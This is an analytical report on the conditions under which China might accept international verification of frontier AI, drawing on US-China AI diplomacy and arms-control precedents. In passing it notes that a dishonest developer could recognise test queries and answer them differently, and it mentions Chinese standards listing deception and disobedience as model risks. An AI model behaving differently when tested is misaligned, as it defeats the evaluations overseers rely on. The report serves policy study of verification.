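# Conditions under which China might accept verification of frontier AI development

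## What verification would ask of China

In arms control, verification means checking whether a state keeps an agreement. For frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), foreign governments or an international body would gather evidence on how Chinese companies and institutes train, test and release these models, and US developers would face the same checks. No treaty yet limits frontier AI development, so there are only proposals for verifying it. These proposals depend on China because most frontier development happens there and in the United States.

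Chinese scholars take part in the discussion of verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese, American and European authors, argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation on cross-border risks. But scholars do not speak for the Chinese government, and judging what it would let others check requires knowing what they would ask to check.

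### What counts as verification

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the usual definition of verification, which is the process of gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties comply with an agreement. Sixteen government experts agreed by consensus on nearly the same wording in a 2007 report, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2008) reissued as *Verification in all its aspects*. One of them was Zhang Yan, then head of the arms control department at China's foreign ministry, so the concept is already familiar to Chinese diplomats. The experts called multilateral, treaty-bound verification desirable, but they recorded a concern that it may not always be appropriate or feasible, and allowed that states unable to verify an agreement with confidence might go ahead by other means.

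Monitoring is the part of verification that collects data, such as readings from a power meter in a data centre. Deciding whether the electricity went into a forbidden training run is a judgement, and the same experts left final responsibility for such judgements with governments.

Verification differs from transparency, confidence-building, dialogue and enforcement. Transparency is openness in general, so a company that publishes its safety tests is being transparent even if nobody can check them. Confidence-building covers steps that lower suspicion, such as announcing a military exercise in advance. Dialogue requires no commitment, and without one there is nothing to verify. Enforcement means trying to stop or punish a breach after somebody has found it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point to the nuclear case, where the International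 Atomic Energy Agency does the checking and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. They add that some AI hardware would both verify and enforce, such as a chip that blocks forbidden jobs. For the inspected government, accepting a device that can stop its data centre working is very different from accepting one that only reports on it.

A verification method's intrusiveness is how much access it requires to sites, staff, hardware, code or data. Inspectors nearly always see more than they came to inspect. Arms control partly addresses this through managed access, which lets the host cover unrelated equipment with shrouds, switch off certain computers or confine inspectors to randomly chosen areas. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, warns that with AI even basic facts, such as a data centre's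 location or computing capacity, could reveal strategic information.

### What an agreement might limit

Baker and colleagues argue that much of the work of verification is the same for every rule, because the verifier has to establish which models, code and data a developer actually used. The other evidence needed differs considerably from one rule to another.

Researchers have worked out a cap on the size of training runs in more detail than any other rule. The cap limits compute, the processing power used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) includes a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation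 that favours halting the development of superintelligence. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The paper estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover even models that are no longer new.

Verifying such a cap relies on physical evidence, so a verifier has to know where the chips are and add up the computation they performed. If a data centre's total capacity over some period, minus the work the verifier has confirmed, is below the threshold, no forbidden run can have taken place entirely within it. The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. At roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, even 16 chips could reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks,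 though they would need about four years to reach 10²⁴.

Verifying a limit on dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a user build a biological weapon, requires test results instead. Arms control precedents help less here. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could tell missile types apart by their neutron signatures, a measurement that trained experts on either side could confirm. No comparable instrument detects in advance what harm an AI model might do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists three requirements: the testers must have the right model, neither side may steal secrets during the test, and the test must be good enough to produce meaningful results. Better hardware could help with the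 first two, but the third is a scientific problem.

Verifying a rule against releasing models before testing means checking that the test came first and that the model now in use is the one the testers saw. Outsiders can check some of this by using the product. But they would miss any system that a developer or an army runs privately, as Baker and colleagues point out, and a dishonest developer might recognise test queries and answer them differently.

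Limits on AI research, including research that AI systems carry out themselves, are the hardest to check. Like caps on training, they are a form of pacing, the deliberate limiting of how fast capabilities advance. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, one American and one Chinese. Developers had produced around half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail at scale, so researchers who want to advance the frontier still need larger and more visible trials. To check the smaller experiments, a verifier would depend on whistleblowers, interviews, code reviews and auditors who work in the laboratory full time. AI systems that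 do research are easier to copy and hide than human researchers, but watching them closely raises fewer legal objections.

### A ladder of intrusiveness

Proposals for China differ mostly in how far they would reach into the country. The six rungs below run from least to most access.

1. Exchange of testing methods. Chinese and American laboratories show each other how they test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Neither side sees the other's models.
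2. Incident notification. One government warns the other about a dangerous AI failure or misuse. The channel for AI incidents that Beijing and Washington agreed in September 2026 to set up, on which Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported for the Associated Press, belongs here.
3. Declarations. China lists its large data centres and gives notice of a big training run before it starts. In a version that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, companies that rent out computing power check for the notice before they grant access.
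4. Remote or hardware-based monitoring. Chips in a Chinese data centre show roughly where they are by answering signals from servers in known places, so that the delay limits how far away they can be.
5. Routine on-site inspection. Inspectors visit a declared data centre on a schedule the host knows in advance and check a random sample of chips against the declaration.
6. Challenge inspection. Inspectors demand entry at short notice to a building that another government suspects of hiding an undeclared AI cluster.

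Exchanging methods and reporting incidents are confidence-building measures, which a country could carry out for years without any verification. Declarations become part of verification only when someone can check them against other evidence. The order of the middle rungs is also debatable. UNIDIR observes that technology can remove the need for inspectors on site but can also be more intrusive than they are, and a sensor that runs all year may reveal more than a team that leaves after two days. Interviews with staff fit best with the two kinds of inspection, because they require the host's permission and usually take place on its territory.

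The ladder does not include national technical means, the arms control term for the satellites and signals intelligence that states use to watch each other without permission. These are an important source of evidence, and several nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow forbade interference with them. The equivalent request to China would be to leave its data centres visible.

Challenge inspections are contentious because requesting one amounts to an accusation. How easily a request can be blocked depends largely on the voting rule. Under what UNIDIR calls a "red light" system, the inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's governing body votes to stop it, whereas a "green light" system requires that body's approval first. The Chemical Weapons Convention, to which China is a party, allows challenge inspections at any facility, with no right of refusal. Scher notes that no state has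 ever requested one.

### Access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart's report, also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that physical access can often substitute for immature verification tools. They consider how Washington and Beijing could each check that the other was keeping a bilateral deal, assuming a cheat with the resources of a major state and a willingness to spend billions of dollars on evasion. They doubt that existing chips are secure against such an opponent. An attacker who extracts the secret key by which a chip identifies itself could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They estimate that sufficiently secure on-chip tools are at least two years away, but that sending people to count chips, keep a register and install cameras was technically feasible immediately.

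That November 2024 estimate was of development time. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still expected chip-based and add-on devices to be open to circumvention until research had made substantial progress, but they judged that whistleblower programmes and interviews could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for hardware useful between states, to an unqualified judgement that it is impossible.

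The least intrusive methods that could still detect cheating need years of engineering, while those available soonest put foreigners inside data centres or invite employees to talk to them. This makes it harder to ease a secretive government into verification. Scher and Thiergart themselves call the inspection route politically difficult.

The substitution has limits, though, because counting chips establishes where they are but reveals little about what they compute. To find out, a verifier might have to rerun part of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult. They see more promise in restricting the flow of data between groups of chips, so that the groups can be used to answer users' questions but cannot easily be combined for one large training run. Inspectors could confirm this restriction by examining the equipment without reading any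 code, so a host could let them into the building and still keep its software private. Some governments might also prefer inspectors, whom they can escort under managed-access rules, over a sealed device that they suspect contains a back door.

### What "accept" can mean, and who would have to accept

Accepting verification could mean at least four things. China could agree to discuss it, sign an agreement that includes it, implement that agreement, or keep complying when doing so harms its interests.

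A government can enter talks to learn what the other side wants or to look responsible, without committing to much. Signing an agreement is a greater commitment, but how much greater depends on how easily the state can withdraw. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a state be able to withdraw from a cap on training compute in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Easy withdrawal makes a state more likely to sign, but it also makes the signature weaker evidence that the state intends to stay in the agreement.

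Implementation depends on laws, budgets and responsive officials. States can fail at it unintentionally, and the 2007 expert panel treated inadvertent breaches separately from deliberate ones, recommending advice and help for states that commit them inadvertently. States can also fail on purpose while complying with the letter of the text, for instance by raising legal objections until an inspection is no longer useful.

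China would find compliance hardest if a rule blocked a training run that its leaders thought they needed, or if inspectors asked to enter a sensitive site. Finke assumes that the parties could not shut down each other's AI development and concludes that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation would be a weak restraint on China and the United States alike if breaking the rules seemed to offer a large enough advantage.

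"Beijing" is also shorthand for several institutions with different interests. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from the China centre of the Asia Society, an American organisation, describes them. The foreign ministry represents China in AI talks but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the others. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content, data and algorithms, and companies need its clearance to offer generative AI services. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, while the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, has a growing role in data centres. The Ministry of State Security covers intelligence, and the Ministry of Public Security polices networks and protects critical infrastructure. The People's Liberation Army follows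 AI through its own channel. No single body combines expertise in frontier risks with authority over the rest. According to the briefing, a leader's endorsement without such a body is likely to produce "a channel rather than a process".

Diplomats could probably arrange an exchange of testing methods through the universities and institutes that already advise them. A credible list of data centres would need the cooperation of the industry ministry and the state planners. The security services and the army would have to agree before an inspector could enter a cluster with military users, and the foreign ministry cannot order either to do so.

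## What Beijing has said and agreed to so far

Between 2024 and 2026, China and the United States agreed to talk about AI, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and to warn each other of AI incidents. Nothing they have published on these agreements lets either country check what the other is doing. Beijing has accepted incident notification, the second rung on the ladder of intrusiveness, at least in principle. It may also be moving towards the first rung, an exchange of testing methods.

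### From Geneva to Beijing

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to researchers at Fudan University. Officials held one round, in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Asia Society briefing, White House and State Department officials led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists China's science and industry ministries, state planners and cyberspace regulator in supporting roles. Some of the bodies whose cooperation would be needed for verification therefore took part, but none of them led the Chinese side.

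Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the delegations were poorly matched because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Washington complained about the misuse of AI, and Beijing complained about American restrictions.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of principle and is not on the ladder, since it gives neither side access to anything. It does not restrict how anyone trains a model, and neither government has published a way to confirm that the other's command system complies with it. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University, expects confirming compliance to remain difficult. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun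 and colleagues, 2026), he lists verification among the problems that complicate dialogue on AI and nuclear weapons, and advises the two countries to build on the existing principle before they attempt substantive military talks.

The Geneva channel did not continue under the new US administration. When Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both sides promised further cooperation on AI. But by September 2026, the two governments had gone more than two years without official AI talks (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

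Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the process. On 19 May the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The statement, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no agenda, date or list of participants. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already given more detail. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, he spoke of "AI protocols" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and expected talks within four to eight weeks. The talks took about four months to begin. Later in the year, an American official again described an understanding in some detail, while Beijing confirmed only that it existed or said nothing.

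### The September agreement and the incident channel

Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent in New York on 20 September 2026, four days before Xi and Trump held talks in Washington. He Lifeng and Bessent discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026), an AFP report carried by eNCA. China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, in a statement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

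Talks on AI had moved from a foreign ministry department to a trade negotiation that includes a vice premier. A vice premier outranks the ministries that would have to open data centres or hand over lists of them, so this channel could in principle achieve more than the Geneva one. But a trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks, because they are now part of the same negotiation as tariffs.

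The agreement came out of Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the White House and Chinese State Council wording side by side, and the two passages are nearly identical. Both provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits, and both provide for a bilateral communication channel for incidents. They differ in three places:

- The White House wrote of "Super Intelligence (SI)", the Trump administration's preferred name for the technology, while the State Council kept "AI".
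- The White House presented the dialogue as already established, and the State Council wrote that the two sides had agreed to establish it.
- The next exchange was to take place "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House announced that both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", but Beijing did not use the term in its own text. This difference in wording may lead the two governments to disagree about which systems the AI safety channel covers.

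Neither passage defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that public statements did not yet specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. Bessent expected each government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

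Even with a well-run channel, each government would decide what to report. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model and Beijing kept quiet, Washington would find out only through its own intelligence or a leak. Beijing would face the same problem if an American laboratory lost control of a model and Washington kept quiet. The channel could lower the risk of a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not produce evidence about how either country develops its models.

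### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the official Chinese account from the state news agency Xinhua, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi asked for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI always under human control. He gave AI one sentence, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal migration and telecom fraud. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account does not mention the AI dialogue, the incident channel or any form of verification.

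Trump refused to go further on AI rules. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that the American position in Shenzhen was that regulation could hamper innovation.

The day after the meeting, Bessent described an agreement that is missing from the Chinese account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the Treasury secretary as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the same interview, he also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule against autonomy in "major military actions". The first version would require a person to take part in every strike that an AI system helps to choose, while the second could leave smaller engagements to machines. Udinmwen noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in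 charge of military AI* (2026), that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Until Beijing publishes something similar, the evidence for the agreement is one American official's description. Beijing may still do so, since in May the foreign ministry took several days to confirm what Bessent had announced.

It is unclear whether the November round took place, and there appears to be no public record of it or of who would have led either side. When a journalist asked about the date and participants on 8 October, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. As of 17 November, EconoTimes had found no announced date. A week later, a photo caption in Caixin's opinion column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as set for November. Bessent had said beforehand that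 the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count their contacts there as the promised exchange.

The expected agenda is better documented. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be the most basic step.

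A different list appeared on 2 October in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Citing a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, it proposed common standards for grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents and a larger role for other countries. The two governments would agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what should happen if one of them failed to report. This is the closest the public Chinese record comes to the idea of compliance, but the proposal includes no way to discover an incident that a government has concealed.

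The presidents are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that the unresolved issues are a set of tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce, and it lists no AI item among them.

### What Chinese officials have said about losing control

For several years, senior Chinese officials have spoken publicly about the danger of losing control of AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects their statements with dates and references. As the title suggests, MIRI selected the encouraging ones.

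Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council on 18 July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". He called for testing and evaluation throughout a system's life cycle, so that humans could press the stop button at critical moments. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in Davos on 21 January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would bring on a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that everyone ignores. He offered to discuss "robust rules" under the United Nations. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang asked for a global governance framework with broad consensus as soon as possible.

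In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called for constant refinement of measures to "forestall loss of control". He wanted laws, "technological monitoring", early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". He did not say who would monitor whom, and a government could carry out all of these measures entirely at home, so "monitoring" may not mean international verification. According to Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), Xi told Trump at the White House on 24 September that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

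Technical bodies have also raised the concern. In September 2026 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity and AI standards, warned in its safety framework of a self-accelerating trend in AI that includes "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build better AI. It listed deception and disobedience among the risks of models.

However, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called in September 2026 for limits on the pace of frontier AI, the Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed the warnings as fearmongering meant to give the United States an advantage, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Chinese leaders can therefore take loss of control seriously and still distrust an American proposal to prevent it. Their statements give Beijing a reason to want some kind of safeguard, but no official offers in them to let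 foreigners check Chinese laboratories.

### How much weight each kind of source can bear

A speech by Xi is the best evidence of political direction because lower-ranking officials take their wording from it. The repetition of "human control" from July to November suggests a settled position, but the phrase is so broad that it would be hard to show that any country had broken a commitment to it.

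A ministry or State Council text is better evidence of what China has agreed to, especially where Washington has published the same thing. By that test, China's agreement to the dialogue and the incident channel is well established, but its agreement to the understanding on military decisions is not yet. Chinese ministries often publish late and briefly, so an omission from their texts is weaker evidence against an agreement than a denial would be.

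State-media accounts can publish more than ministries are willing to say. Yuyuantantian published an agenda for November six days before Mao declined even to give a date. Such accounts can show what some parts of the system are considering, and the government can easily disown what they publish. Yuyuantantian's agenda is therefore useful as a sign of Chinese interests but should not be treated as an offer.

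Essays by scholars carry the least official authority. AI Safety in China cautions that they do not reflect government policy, though they help to shape the domestic debate. They sometimes propose measures before the government adopts them. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), proposed a communication mechanism for AI incidents, and four months later the governments agreed to one. This does not prove that the proposal influenced them, since American experts wanted the same thing. Xiao also called a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow steps such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation, which are among the least demanding forms of cooperation.

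### The unofficial dialogues

Much of the detailed discussion between the two countries happens in "track two" talks, where scholars and former officials meet without negotiating for their governments. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of these participants at think tanks and universities. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have run one such dialogue since October 2019. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds and issued three reports on terminology, and they kept meeting during the two years when official talks stopped.

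More than 30 people, including former senior Pentagon official Colin Kahl, attended the 13th round in Dubai in November 2025. They worked through specific scenarios to develop a scheme for sorting AI risks into tiers, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025). At the next round, in Munich in February 2026, more than 40 participants tried to clarify what each side means by "loss of control" and discussed misuse by non-state actors, according to CISS (2026).

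These topics match the first item on Yuyuantantian's list for the official talks, which was to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. The account had interviewed core participants in track-two dialogues, which may explain the overlap. Agreeing on definitions is a modest step, but nobody can decide when to use the incident channel without them. Any later agreement with verification would need them too, because inspectors cannot judge compliance with a rule that the two governments read differently.

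## Does sovereignty rule out inspection?

None of the AI agreements Beijing has reached would send foreign inspectors into China. A familiar explanation is that no agreement ever will, because of how China understands sovereignty. On this argument, inspection by outsiders is interference in a country's internal affairs, and China rejects such interference, so it will reject inspection of AI laboratories or anything else.

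China joined several arms control regimes in the 1980s and 1990s, and international inspectors have since made more than 700 visits to the country under one of them. Chinese officials have said for decades that China will not accept infringements of its sovereignty, but it is doubtful that inspection is an infringement, because a government that admits inspectors under a treaty it helped to write is exercising its sovereignty.

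### Three objections in one word

When Chinese officials appeal to sovereignty, their objection may be legal, political or about the security of the regime, and satisfying each kind of objection would require something different.

The legal objection is that a state does not have to grant access it has not agreed to. *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a report from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, takes this position on nuclear weapons. It says that transparency should be voluntary and suit each country's conditions, that verification measures "should not be developed away from the specific treaties", and that nobody should pursue a single template for all cases. If China ratified a treaty that allowed inspection, this objection would no longer apply. Until then, Beijing could object that advocates of AI verification want to start building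 the tools before governments negotiate. But the same report supports research on nuclear verification and a group of technical experts to discuss it, which suggests that the ministry objects more to ready-made obligations than to research.

The political objection is that inspectors, or the governments behind them, might use their access to collect unrelated secrets or build a case against China. When China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, it declared that states must not abuse challenge inspections in ways that harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. Ratifying a treaty does not settle this worry, which depends on who employs the inspectors, who can order a visit and what evidence they need to do so. Negotiators can bargain over all of these terms.

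The regime-security objection is about what foreigners would see. The white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from the State Council Information Office, asserts that every country has jurisdiction over the information infrastructure, data and related activities on its territory. It condemns the use of information technology to promote "peaceful evolution", the Communist Party's term for the gradual undoing of its rule through Western influence. That passage is about cyberspace, and the paper does not apply it to AI inspections, but the reasoning extends to them easily. A Chinese chatbot's training data and filters would show inspectors what the authorities do not want people to read. Inspectors from a neutral country would see this as clearly as Americans would, so changing the inspectors' nationality or the voting rules would not remove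 the objection.

### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies widely to civilian industry because some chemicals used in weapons also go into pesticides, plastics and medicines. Member states declare the plants that make or use listed chemicals above set quantities. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit a selection of these plants to check the declarations.

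China has the world's largest chemical industry, so it carries much of this burden. According to the white paper, it had received 701 on-site inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial facilities, and no other member has declared more industrial facilities or received more inspections. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 260 inspections by June 2011 and 710 by March 2025, so the average rose from about 18 a year in the first period to about 33 a year in the second. These are China's own figures, but the OPCW knows how many inspections it has made, so China would have little reason to inflate them.

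China also helps fund the inspectorate. The Chinese delegation to the OPCW (2025) put China's share at more than 20 per cent of the budget, the second largest. This is limited evidence of enthusiasm for inspection, because members' contributions follow the United Nations scale of assessments, and China's share of that has grown with its economy.

China wants more international verification in its dispute with Japan over the large quantities of chemical weapons that Japanese forces left in China at the end of the Second World War. The convention obliges Japan to provide what is needed to destroy them. The white paper criticizes Japan for missing four deadlines and asks the OPCW to strengthen its supervision and verification. The Chinese delegation to the OPCW (2026) pressed Japan again in a statement that also accused the Japanese prime minister of crossing the red line of China's sovereignty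 with remarks about Taiwan. The delegation evidently saw no contradiction between defending sovereignty and asking an international body to oversee work on Chinese soil when another country has the obligation.

China has admitted foreign inspectors, but the chemical record shows only that it did so under limited conditions. Most of these visits were routine checks of commercial plants that China had declared, on terms that apply to every member, and none was a challenge inspection.

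### Nuclear safeguards that stop short of the weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states, including China, to keep nuclear weapons. All other members must put their nuclear material under safeguards, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody has diverted it to a bomb. The five don't have to accept safeguards, but all of them have volunteered some civilian facilities, partly to show other countries that accepting safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage.

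China's agreement with the agency has been in force since September 1989, according to the IAEA. China offers a list of facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect. The foreign ministry's 2026 report lists 30 facilities, including power and research reactors, a fuel element production line and a uranium enrichment plant. The offer of the enrichment plant has some substance, because enrichment can also produce material for weapons. China was also the first of the five to bring into force an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access so that it can look for undeclared activity. China signed the protocol in December 1998, and it took effect in March 2002.

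China's Additional Protocol with the IAEA does less than its name suggests. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that the protocols of all five nuclear-weapon states differ significantly from the IAEA's model (NTI 2021). The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks states' nuclear commitments, marks China's as "partial". In a country without nuclear weapons, the protocol helps the agency establish that there is no secret weapons programme. China openly and lawfully has a weapons programme, which the inspectors have no mandate to examine.

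During negotiations on the model protocol, the United States similarly said it would accept the provisions subject to a national security exclusion, according to the American analysis *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. China therefore did not accept any terms that placed it below the other nuclear powers.

Chinese officials have accepted foreign inspectors in the nuclear industry, which they regard as strategic, for more than 35 years. When the IAEA selected China's high-temperature gas-cooled reactor for safeguards, the two sides developed the procedures for the new design together. But China decided which sites the IAEA could choose from. A similar arrangement for AI could not verify a cap on training runs, because a developer could break the cap in a data centre that its government had not offered for inspection.

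### Test-ban stations without a treaty in force

The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) forbids all nuclear explosions. China was among the first to sign it, but neither China nor the United States has ratified it. The treaty cannot take effect until both of them and several other named states do. A provisional organisation, known as the CTBTO, is building the monitoring network, which uses seismic stations to detect tremors, infrasound stations for low-frequency waves in the air, and radionuclide stations for radioactive particles. The network was about 60 per cent complete in 2006 when 20 of its stations detected a small North Korean test, as Tibor Tóth, then head of the organisation, wrote in a preface to Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009).

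According to the CTBTO, China's part of its monitoring network will have 12 facilities: two primary and four auxiliary seismic stations, two infrasound stations, three radionuclide stations and a laboratory. Under the treaty, the host country owns and operates the stations on its territory, while the organisation's technical secretariat has authority over the network as a whole. Every member has equal access to the data. The readings leave the country continuously, but Chinese staff look after the instruments.

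Progress has been slow. Chinese officials did not agree until 2013 to begin supplying data to the centre in Vienna for testing and evaluation, which the CTBTO called the first formal step towards certifying the stations. The first certification came in December 2016, twenty years after China signed. By April 2026 six of the 12 facilities had been certified, most recently the Kunming infrasound station in August 2025, and officials were still choosing a site for the infrasound station in Beijing. The pace does not prove reluctance, since technical and budgetary problems can explain some delay in any country, but it shows how long even a willing signatory can take to move from agreeing to monitoring to supplying data that others can rely on. AI capabilities change too quickly for verification on a similar timetable to be of much use.

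China has had good reason to value the network. In February 2026, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs answered an American accusation that China had secretly carried out a nuclear explosive test in June 2020 by quoting Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary. Floyd had stated that the network detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. The finding does not fully clear China, since such sensors can miss a very small or muffled explosion. But Beijing chose to cite an international monitoring body, fed partly by instruments in China, against a rival government's claims, rather than call the matter an internal affair.

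An on-site inspection might have settled the question, but nobody can request one until the treaty enters into force.

### Who can send inspectors, and on whose evidence

The 1994–1996 test-ban talks in Geneva were the first major disarmament negotiations that China attended from start to finish. China tested nuclear weapons during the talks and was the last of the five nuclear powers to stop. Towards the end, its delegation held out on two points, according to CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford University summary of a report sympathetic to Beijing's position. One was that every state able to test must join before the treaty could take effect, and the other was the possible abuse of on-site inspections.

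Much of the argument over abuse was about how many votes should be needed to approve an inspection. The chair's draft of June 1996 would have required a simple majority of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, or 26 states. China wanted two-thirds, or 34. After talks between the United States and China that summer, the threshold became 30, halfway between the two.

The Chemical Weapons Convention had settled the same issue the opposite way three years earlier. Its Article IX makes a challenge inspection very hard to stop.

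| | Chemical challenge inspection | Test-ban on-site inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Council vote | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 members vote against it within 12 hours | Needs 30 of 51 members in favour, within 96 hours |
| The two states in dispute | Take no part in the decision | May speak but not vote |
| Basis for the request | All appropriate information behind the concern | Data from the international network, technical intelligence from a state, or both |
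| Minimum notice before inspectors arrive | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| Possible penalty for abuse | Paying some of the cost | Losing for a time the right to request inspections or to sit on the Council |
| Status | In force, never used | Not in force |

The Chemical Weapons Convention favors the state that requests an inspection. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 states, find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. If the United States requested an inspection in China while both sat on the Council, neither could vote, which would leave 39 states. The Western group holds ten seats, so it would have nine votes without the United States. If those nine refused to block the inspection, China would have to admit the inspectors even if the other 30 states voted to block it.

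The test-ban rule favors the accused state. If both disputants were again on the Council and unable to vote, 49 states would remain, and the United States would need the support of 30. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so 20 governments could block the inspection by abstaining. North America and Western Europe have ten seats on this Council, including the American one, and Eastern Europe has seven. Even if all the other states in those regions supported the United States, it would need at least 14 more votes from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and the rest of Asia, where China has considerable influence. American allies such as Japan and Australia would make up some of the difference, but not all of it.

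The test-ban treaty protects an accused state most before inspectors enter the country. Once an inspection has begun, the inspectors must report on their progress within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the Council votes to end it. They need a further majority vote in favour to drill for evidence underground or to stay beyond the normal 60 days.

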